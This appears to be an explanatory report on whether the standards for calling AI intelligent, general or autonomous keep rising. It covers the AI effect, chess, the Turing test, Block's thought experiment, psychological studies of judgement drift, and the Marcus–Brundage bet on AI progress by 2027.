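# Whether the Standards for AI Capability and Autonomy Stop Rising, and What Full Automation Would Lead To

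## The question and its terms

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as winning after a contest has started. The phrase comes from British sport. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), it is a complaint that sceptics pick a feat that would show a machine to be intelligent, then pick a harder one once engineers build a machine that performs it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recounts a friend's version of the complaint. The friend argued that AI already has humanlike intelligence, because most people in 1995 would have said so if shown today's systems. People treated chess as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and put much less weight on it afterwards. In the Turing test, proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person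 and a machine and has to say which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, and the news drew little attention. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for people's habit of no longer regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

As machines take over one task after another, people have also begun to talk of "full automation", a condition in which machines can do, or actually do, all the work that humans now do for pay. This report examines whether the standards for calling AI capable or autonomous must ever stop rising, and what would result if a society handed most of its tasks to machines.

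### Terms

A goalpost is a standard that an AI system must meet before people grant it a label such as "intelligent", "general" or "autonomous". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. People often confuse the two, but a benchmark only produces a score, and people still have to decide whether that score justifies the label. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system has to work out what the goal is and how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has achieved a near-perfect score, but *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a researchers' association, notes that the foundation warns against treating such a score as proof of artificial general intelligence. The score also depends on the harness,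 the software around a model that determines its memory and tools. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition "little to no human oversight". It seems better to leave oversight out of the definition, because an assistant that asks permission before each purchase is still pursuing a goal over many steps. How much permission it needs is part of its autonomy, which is how much a system does, and may do, without a human directing or approving each step.

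Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth of ability, though people dispute the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Breadth and level of ability are separate scales. In the September 2026 magazine article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn from text to predict the next word), which were general but barely articulate.

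Bengio and colleagues define automation as using technology to perform tasks with less human involvement or none. A job is made up of many tasks. A travel agent, for example, looks up fares, types passport numbers into forms, calms stranded customers and takes the blame when a booking goes wrong. Software that fills in the forms has automated one of these tasks. The agent's job disappears only if machines take over every task that customers will still pay for, or if the employer divides the remaining tasks among fewer people. Economists also describe jobs as "exposed" to AI. As Bengio and colleagues use the term, an occupation is exposed if AI could affect it at all, including by making the people in it better at their work, so a figure for exposed jobs is not a forecast of job losses.

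### What AI systems can do in December 2026

As of early December 2026, AI systems can solve mathematics problems that no one had solved before, but they still fail at a good deal of ordinary office work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it working with Claude, the company's model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. OpenAI's model Astra, which newer versions have since followed, scored 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports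 that the same model scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, puts the time Astra can work alone at 12 hours if half its attempts may fail and at 70 minutes if only one in five may.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that, three days after the Riemann announcement, some people were already wondering whether it marked the beginning of superintelligence. Others will certainly say that a proof, however hard, is the wrong kind of evidence. Whether they would be moving the goalposts depends on how one defines that phrase.

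### Four things people call moving the goalposts

Suppose a company advertises its travel-booking assistant as autonomous. In January everyone agrees this means that the assistant completes a booking by itself once the customer names a place and a date. By June the assistant can do this, but a critic now says that a truly autonomous assistant would decide whether the trip was worth taking. The critic has changed the meaning of "autonomous", even though the assistant has not got worse and nobody has tested anything new.

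The meaning of "AGI" has changed in this way. The researchers who took up the idea in the lean years of the 1990s expected AGI to come first and superintelligence to grow out of it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or something else, such as consciousness. Anyone who uses the word in one of these newer senses can deny that AGI exists without disputing any facts about what current systems do.

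The test can also change while the meaning stays the same. Suppose reviewers try the assistant on a hundred simple return flights. It and its main rival both get 98 right, so the test is useless for choosing between them. The reviewers then write a hundred new cases involving missed connections and passengers whose names do not match their passports. The assistant's score falls to 60, although neither the assistant nor the reviewers' idea of a good one has changed.

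METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, expanded its test suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, with 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR attributed most of the resulting changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise, so a model's estimate could change even if the model had not. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) gives that as the reason for building much longer ones as systems improve.

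Customers also raise their standards as they get used to a product and want a better one, even if their definition of autonomy stays the same. A customer who was delighted in January that an assistant found her a flight might be annoyed in December that it booked her a hotel an hour from her conference. Real-time spoken translation and building a website in seconds, which Scientific American lists among things that might have caused panic in the 1990s, are now ordinary software features.

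Last, people may demand more unsupervised work. At first the customer approves every step of a booking, then only the payment. Eventually she gives the assistant a card and a budget for the year. She may want the same trips as before, but the assistant has to be much more reliable if she is never going to check its work. Suppose a trip takes 20 steps and the assistant gets each one right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors. While she checks every step, she catches the occasional mistake and loses a minute. Once she stops checking, the chance that a whole trip comes out right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent, so nearly one trip in five goes wrong. To get 99 trips in 100 right, the assistant would need to succeed on about 99.95 percent of steps, which is a twentieth of its original error rate.

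Developers currently settle for something in between. According to OpenAI, when a user doesn't answer one of Astra's questions during a coding task, the model continues with sensible assumptions where it can but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

In a real dispute, these shifts are hard to tell apart. Huxiu describes a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Someone who answers a claim of AGI with "it can't even run a shop" might mean that generality includes commercial judgement, that shopkeeping is a better test than mathematics, or that no system deserves the label until people can leave it alone for four months. The losses are decent evidence, from a single case, about what happened when an AI ran a business, but they don't help settle what "general" should mean.

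### Two senses of "endpoint"

An endpoint of standards or automation can be either the state in which the process stops or the purpose it serves. In the *Physics*, Aristotle complained of a poet who confused the two by writing of death as the end for which a man was born. Death comes last, but Aristotle objected that "not every stage that is last claims to be an end", only the one that is best. The travel assistant stops when the confirmation email goes out, but the customer's purpose is to be at her sister's wedding. If the assistant books a seat on the wrong day, the process has stopped without serving that purpose.

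A standard for AI could stop rising because people got bored of the argument or because testers ran out of harder tasks to set, but neither would show that the standard was set at the right level. Automation could likewise stop when no paid task remained, or well before then if the machines needed for the remaining tasks cost more than the people they would replace, or if a legislature banned them. Forecasting can address where automation will stop, but not what it is for, because that depends on what is worth having.

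Public statements move from one to the other. In January 2025, at a press conference on AI infrastructure with the US president, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming very soon and then that it was "not the goal", because superintelligence would follow. The purpose he gave, solving problems that nobody had ever thought could be solved, was so loose that it would be hard to say when anyone had achieved it. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) begin with Son's remark and argue that "AGI" is a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build it. The charge about motives is difficult to prove, but the vagueness is easier to establish, and critics of the industry are not alone in noticing it. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, also finds that there is no generally accepted empirical test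 for AGI.

### Why the two questions belong together

A government might promise every citizen an income once machines can do most paid work, or promise to halt the training of stronger systems once they reach human level. It would then need a way to tell when machines had met the standard. If people raised the standard each time machines met it, the government would never have to keep its promise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the underlying gap, in which capabilities really advance but researchers discover that they share no rule for judging generality from those advances. One of its examples is a research team's claim in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of AGI.

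The standard for AGI can also be lowered. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already said of Astra that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also had a commercial interest in the claim. A government that relied on such announcements could act years too early, with no better grounds for its timing than a government that waited for ever.

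Either government would need a stopping rule, which is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the person setting a standard will agree that a system has met it for good. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to write something like one into a contract. Under the terms of 28 October 2025, OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Scientific American asked at the time how the experts would decide, but nobody found out before the companies signed new terms on 27 April 2026. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), those terms replaced the panel's verdict with end dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's licence. A date is easier to apply than AGI because both parties can tell when it has arrived, but 2030 will come whether or not machines can do most of the work people do for pay. A society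 that used a date as its stopping rule would therefore know when to act but have no particular reason to think it was the right time.

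## Why standards rise as machines improve

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper in which Alan Turing proposed his test, lists things his contemporaries said no machine would ever do. These included falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly, learning from experience and doing anything really new. The world had only a handful of computers at the time, and Turing thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each built for a narrow purpose. He also noticed that people were rarely impressed by an explanation of how a machine might do one of these things, because they assumed that the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base".

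Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this habit in a one-line theorem. He is usually misquoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, the version the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Tesler says in *CV*, an online record of his career, that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence.

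The rewording changes the meaning. Hofstadter's version describes a research field that loses its successful programs to other fields, which leaves AI researchers with the problems nobody has solved. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called this an "odd paradox." This happened with speech recognition and software that reads printed text, and nobody had to change their mind about intelligence. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. Anyone who held to it could never call a machine intelligent, whatever the machine did, so no stopping rule would be possible.

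### Chess

Hofstadter is also the best-documented case of someone changing his mind about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions, about 200 million a second by the time it won the 1997 rematch, and critics objected that this was brute force without understanding.

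According to Scientific American, Hofstadter himself argued that once machines have an ability, people dismiss it as mechanical to keep humans distinct. His critics might accuse him of the same habit. In 1996 he may have been protecting human pride, or he may have just learned that a machine could play chess superbly and do nothing else. The next section considers whether that entitled him to a new standard.

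His case is useful because his views are on record from both before and after. Most complaints about moving goalposts compare statements from different decades, which often come from different people. Some people's standards never changed. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who wrote in 1995 that computers had already been thinking for 35 years. If everyone who is satisfied leaves the public debate and only the sceptics stay, the standard will seem to rise even though no individual has raised theirs.

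### The Turing test in 2025

The Turing test remained a standard for AI capability much longer than chess did, mainly because machines kept failing it. In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass in the standard three-party form, in which judges had five minutes to question a person and a machine side by side. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games.

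If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its games, so it did better than the real people it was compared with. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent, which is not reliably different from chance. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When GPT-4.5 was instructed only to convince the judge that it was human, its rate fell to 36 percent. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23 percent, which suggests that the judges weren't just guessing.

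Five minutes is a short test, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so this version used GPT-5, which judges took for the human 59 percent of the time.

Some people who noticed the result wanted AI to do more. One response to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the result, set a further condition that AI would have to meet before anyone should say it had passed. Bergen, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because everyone already knows that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can.

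Jones and Bergen have evidence for their reading, though it could look like a case of the AI effect in which the people who reported that a machine had met the standard are also the ones changing it. Turing imagined judges asking about arithmetic, chess and poetry, but the judges in 2025 made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. One of the better clues that a partner was human was that the partner didn't know something. Turing had partly expected this. He suggested that a machine playing his game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

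The Turing test's standard changes over time because judges compare each partner with their current idea of a machine. Jones and Bergen point out that results could change quickly as that idea changes. The human contestants can also improve. Brian Christian, a writer who was once one of the humans in a Turing test competition, thought the contest to watch would be the one a year after a machine first passed, when people would come back and try harder.

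### Explaining the trick

One explanation for the AI effect is that a feat loses its mystery once people know how the machine does it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once researchers work out a piece of intelligence, people call it "just computation". Deep Blue fits this explanation because its engineers could describe exactly how it chose a move, and nothing in their description sounded like thinking.

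Large language models fit this explanation less well, because nobody can trace in full how one arrives at a proof, yet people dismiss them in much the same words. The Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin told Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, that people responded to each advance by saying it was only mimicry and pattern matching, even though humans also learn by imitation. So people may dismiss a machine just because they know it has some mechanism, as Turing suspected. If that is the whole objection, no performance could answer it, since every machine has a mechanism and brains presumably have one too.

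The evidence here is mostly anecdotal. A proper test would show two groups the same performance, explain to only one group how the machine works, and ask both how intelligent the machine was. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of knowing that a machine did it.

### Protecting what is distinctively human

People may also raise the standard because they want humans to stay special. Psychologists explain this kind of motive with social identity theory, according to which people define their own group by contrast with other groups. Monin and his colleague Erik Santoro wondered whether AI had become one of those other groups.

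Two researchers drew up a list of 20 human traits. Half were traits that AI seemed to share, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces, and half seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20 traits, but by a small margin on the shared ones and a large margin on the rest. About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Simmons reports that the people who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than the people who read about trees did. The pair ran five studies with a total of 5,111 participants, and in one of them just telling people that AI was improving produced the same shift.

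Santoro and Monin expected people to downgrade logic and language once machines had them, but people still rated these shared traits as highly as before and just put more weight on the others. This failed prediction is the one that matters most for the AI effect as Tesler described it. The experiments also tested what people think makes someone human, which is a different question from what makes something intelligent. A person could decide that love matters more than logic to being human and still call a chess computer clever.

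In 1950, Turing listed using words properly among the things he had heard people say a machine would never do. By the time of these experiments, language was listed as an ability that humans and machines share, while humour, morality and love, which were also on Turing's list, were still listed as only human. Participants read their articles in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened or will become inured. The experiments can't answer that, because they measured reactions to a single article and did not follow anyone over time.

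There is better evidence that people mark machines down for being machines. In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues showed people the same artwork with different labels. People found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as AI-made, a difference that the artwork's quality can't explain. The effect was larger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. This shows a double standard at only one point in time, though, and researchers would need repeated surveys to find out whether it grows as AI-made pictures improve.

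### Getting used to success

Customers want more from a product once they are used to it. This adaptation can happen even when pride is not involved and nobody has explained how the machine works.

The closest laboratory evidence comes from a study of colour judgment, not AI. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue end of the range fell from half to 6 percent over the series, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix kept judging the dots as before.

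The shift was hard to prevent. In a study of 39 students, it appeared even though those who saw fewer blue dots over time knew in advance that this would happen. In another study, of 91 students, some were told to stay consistent and some could also win a $10 bonus for doing so, and the shift appeared in both groups. The last study found it in more complicated judgements, with 84 students acting as members of an ethics board and ruling on 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 percent, students started to reject ambiguous ones of a kind they had earlier approved.

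The paper reports the size of the effect as a coefficient in a statistical model, which is hard to translate into everyday terms. In the first study the coefficient was 12.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.85 to 16.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a later pilot experiment that found a shift of 0.6 standard deviations under similar conditions, which psychologists would usually call medium.

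In AI, the most obvious thing becoming rarer is failure. As a travel assistant makes fewer serious mistakes, its users may start to count a mediocre hotel as a mistake and report that the assistant is as unreliable as ever. Impressive feats, meanwhile, are becoming more common. Levari and colleagues also tested what happens when something becomes more common. They showed 22 students blue dots with increasing frequency and found that the students grew stricter about what they called blue. If people judge "intelligent" behaviour in the same way, they should grow stricter about what they call intelligent as they see more of it.

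Judging AI is still very different from judging dots. The students judged items along one simple scale for less than a day, while AI systems keep doing new kinds of things over years. A more serious limitation is that the effect depends on participants not being told whether they are right. Lyu and colleagues ran the dot task online and analysed 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue as blue dots grew rare, as the Harvard students had, but with feedback they narrowed it. In the pilot, the reversed effect was twice as large as the original one.

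In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, people who first did the task with feedback showed no widening afterwards, even once the feedback had stopped. If the same is true of judging AI, drift should be weakest on a test with an answer key and strongest in an argument about "real" intelligence, where nobody finds out that they were wrong. Writing down what counts as success, and checking judgements against it, might then work better than telling people to be consistent.

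### Misjudging which tasks are hard

Standards can also rise because people picked the wrong task to begin with. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because humans are not very good at it.

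Early AI researchers mostly judged how hard a task was by how much effort it took them. Brooks remarked that they treated intelligence as whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, which included chess and symbolic mathematics but not telling a chair from a coffee cup. After making progress on the supposedly hard problems, many assumed that the easy ones would soon follow. Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

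On this view, chess looked like a sensible proxy for general ability because a person who plays it well can usually also hold a conversation, learn a new game and find the way home. Deep Blue could play chess but do none of those other things. People who then asked for more were correcting a mistaken inference, and may have had no wish to keep humans ranked above machines. The same applies to anyone who sees a model solve research mathematics and then asks whether it can do an office job, because GPT-6 Astra scored much worse on professional work than on the hardest mathematics problems.

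The evolutionary part of the theory has not held up so well. Recognising faces and voices is an ancient ability, so by Moravec's reasoning it should have been among the last that machines acquired. But according to Scientific American, a vision model beat estimated human performance at classifying objects in 2015, more than a decade before AI settled famous conjectures. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on and cannot predict which will be hard. The more modest point that a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines still holds.

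This cause of rising standards has a limit. Each surprise teaches people something about what a given skill does and doesn't imply, and in principle they could learn enough to choose a test they would still accept after a machine passed it. Pride and habituation lack this limit because the next success can trigger them again.

### Crediting machines with too much

People also make the opposite mistake of overestimating machines. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. If a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come here, ELIZA would ask whether he had made her come here. Users began to believe that it understood them, some even after hearing how it worked. Weizenbaum was appalled, and wrote that brief contact with a simple program could "induce powerful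 delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read human traits into simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA kept impressing people, which suggests that knowing how a program works doesn't always destroy the impression of intelligence, but Weizenbaum may have overstated how deluded its users were. The sociologist Sherry Turkle found that some users tried to trick the program and expose it as a mere machine, while many more avoided questions that would make it talk nonsense. She thought they wanted to keep up the illusion. The judges in the 2025 Turing test weren't simply gullible either. Many who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

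Surveys show the same generosity outside the laboratory. Anthis and Ladak (2024) report results from a nationally representative survey of 3,500 Americans, conducted in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to have feelings or experiences, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Perceptions of mind in AI and moral concern for it had both risen since 2021. Yet 63 percent wanted to ban AI smarter than humans.

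The survey is hard to reconcile with a public that withholds credit each time machines improve. A large minority attributed feelings to machines, and Santoro and Monin's participants regarded feelings as distinctively human. But the survey concerned sentience rather than general intelligence, and opinions from 2023 are weak evidence of how many people in December 2026 think AGI has arrived.

Crediting machines with minds can change how people see one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which people attributed a humanlike mind to machines with social and emotional skills, then judged other people to be less human and treated them worse. These participants saw humans and machines as more alike, which is nearly the reverse of Santoro and Monin's finding that people look for a new difference. When the machines had abilities that no human could have, participants again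 saw humans and machines as different.

How people encounter a machine may explain part of the disagreement. Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI as a rival that was catching up, while ELIZA's users were talking to something that seemed to listen. The same person could thank a chatbot for its sympathy and later tell a friend that it only predicts the next word.

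## When changing the standard is justified

A bad motive for raising a standard doesn't make the new standard wrong. Hofstadter may have been protecting human pride when he gave up on chess in 1996, and he may still have been right that a machine can play it superbly without being generally intelligent. What matters is the reason for the change, and to see what kind of reason would do, it helps to write the accusation out in steps:

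1. A critic said that doing X would show intelligence.
2. A machine now does X.
3. The critic still denies that the machine is intelligent.
4. So the critic is inconsistent.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accused people of repeatedly changing the standard for AI. OpenAI had just announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a $1 million prize. Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said such a result was the time to panic. Now, he wrote, people were playing a "neverending shell game", in which they insist that nobody ever doubted AI could do the latest thing and say they will take notice when it does the next one.

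### Evidence and proof

The word "show" in the first step can mean either "be evidence of" or "prove." A stranger who speaks perfect French has probably lived in France, and that guess is sensible even if she turns out to have learned the language from tapes in Ohio. Chess was evidence of general ability in much the same way, so a critic who offered it as evidence had not promised to accept it as proof.

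Hofstadter did go further by treating general intelligence as a requirement for unbeatable chess, so the first step holds for him. When Deep Blue won, he could consistently either call it generally intelligent or admit that his guess was wrong. Since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, it made sense to give up the guess. So the conclusion doesn't follow even when the first three steps are true, because a critic can take back the original claim if there is a good reason to.

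Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic about current AI, likens the Riemann proof to Deep Blue. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics built up over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. This is a fair point about the method, but the comparison with Deep Blue fits Claude itself less well, since Claude can do many things besides mathematics.

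### Block's machine

The second step can fail because the machine passed the test without having the ability it was meant to measure, like a student who saw the exam paper beforehand. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which can often be gamed, with flexibility in the real world.

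The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* takes this worry to its limit by imagining a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test. People can only type so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block supposes that a large, clever and well-funded team writes down every conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

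The judge types a sentence, A. The machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with A and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. This goes on until the hour is up. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A longer test wouldn't rule out such a machine, since the programmers could write a longer list.

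Block considers the objection that he is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning, which is a philosophical version of the charge of moving the goalposts. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other, so the two are really playing each other. Anyone who had thought Jones was a genius would change their mind on learning this. They wouldn't be redefining "intelligent", because people already discount a performance that only echoes someone else's intelligence.

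Block rules out only one kind of process and doesn't require machines to think as humans do. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like people, even if their psychological mechanisms were quite different. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows that it lacks intelligence, and that Block was wrong to appeal to its inner workings. If that is right, a good enough test of behaviour could still be sufficient to establish intelligence.

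Nobody could build Block's machine. If the two parties type 2,400 words in the hour and only ten different words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10 to the power 2,400 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10 to the power 80 atoms. A real system that copes with whatever people ask must therefore be working out at least some of its answers. Memorisation is still a good explanation of a high score when the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. But it can't explain the Riemann proof, because Block's machine could produce one only if its programmers had found it first.

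Anyone who accuses others of changing the standard also has to identify which system achieved the feat in question. AGI Society notes that OpenAI credited the Navier–Stokes solution to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra then formalised and checked it. Citing both feats as evidence that Astra is generally intelligent wrongly credits it with the other model's solution.

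### The same critic

To show inconsistency, the accuser needs one critic who said both things. Aaronson's charge of a shell game is fair against a person who denied that AI would solve such problems and now claims otherwise, but weak against "the sceptics" as a group, whose members change from one decade to the next.

### A view that no evidence could refute

Those who accuse critics of changing the standard can reasonably reply that each new reason for doubt may be respectable on its own, but a critic who has found one after every success for thirty years will probably find another after the next success, and by then the critic's opinion no longer depends on what machines do.

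Probability theory makes the complaint more exact. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is generally intelligent. She also thinks a generally intelligent system would solve a certain problem 90 percent of the time, and any other system 30 percent of the time. If the system solves it, her estimate should rise to 43 percent. She can still think the system probably isn't intelligent, but she should be less sure. Two more such successes should raise her estimate to 69 and then 87 percent, as long as each is independent evidence. If a failure would have made her more confident that the system isn't intelligent, a success has to make her less confident, and her accusers are entitled to object if successes never do.

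She could argue that the achievements are not independent evidence. Three famous theorems, each with a proof that a computer can check, may all reflect one strength. It would be much harder to attribute a theorem, a well-run shop and a good novel to a single strength.

It also matters who chose the feat, and when. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky says that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign, and that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. He thinks it was reasonable before this to ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. This is a strong answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking. But people named Riemann as a sign of dangerous AI,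 so a critic who never accepted it as a sign of general intelligence can reject it now without being inconsistent.

### What a fair revision needs

*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by a university teacher who writes as gus1365199, uses a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to tell a good revision from an excuse. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, added more circles to their model to fit awkward observations, but the circles predicted nothing new. Lakatos called the first kind of research programme progressive and the second degenerating.

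The essay counts the ARC-AGI benchmarks as progressive because they come from a positive theory of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and because each version specifies in advance what would qualify as success. That seems right, but such a series could continue forever unless its designer also says when it ends, as François Chollet has.

A critic who raises the standard should have a reason other than that a machine met the old one. "Deep Blue can't do anything else" is such a reason, because anyone could check it without caring who won the match, whereas "If a machine can do it, it isn't intelligence" relies only on the machine's success. The critic may still discover a good reason because the machine succeeded. In the essay, a student with text-only friendships online had always assumed that she and her friends would meet if they were ever in the same town. She noticed this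 assumption, and that it mattered to her, only when she thought about AI companions, whom she could never meet.

The new standard should also apply to people. A friend who is too ill to leave hospital can't meet up either, but most people would still call him a friend, so the student's condition needs revising. Block's objection is stronger because it counts against Jones as much as against a machine. Marcus observes that Alpöge guided Claude for months. Such heavy guidance is a good reason to doubt that Claude could have done the work alone, but a weak reason to deny that it was intelligent, since a doctoral student whose supervisor picks the problem and suggests the approach is still intelligent.

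Finally, the critic should state what would settle the matter, preferably before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, observers can't tell a series of individually reasonable revisions from a refusal ever to agree.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Marcus has done this more explicitly than most critics. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success on eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even at those stakes, though the announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. An early forecast on the prediction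 site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83 percent chance.

An ordinary adult might be expected to do four of the tasks: follow a new film, follow a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert, who would have to write persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. The other four are at the limit of what anyone can do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and converting arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check.

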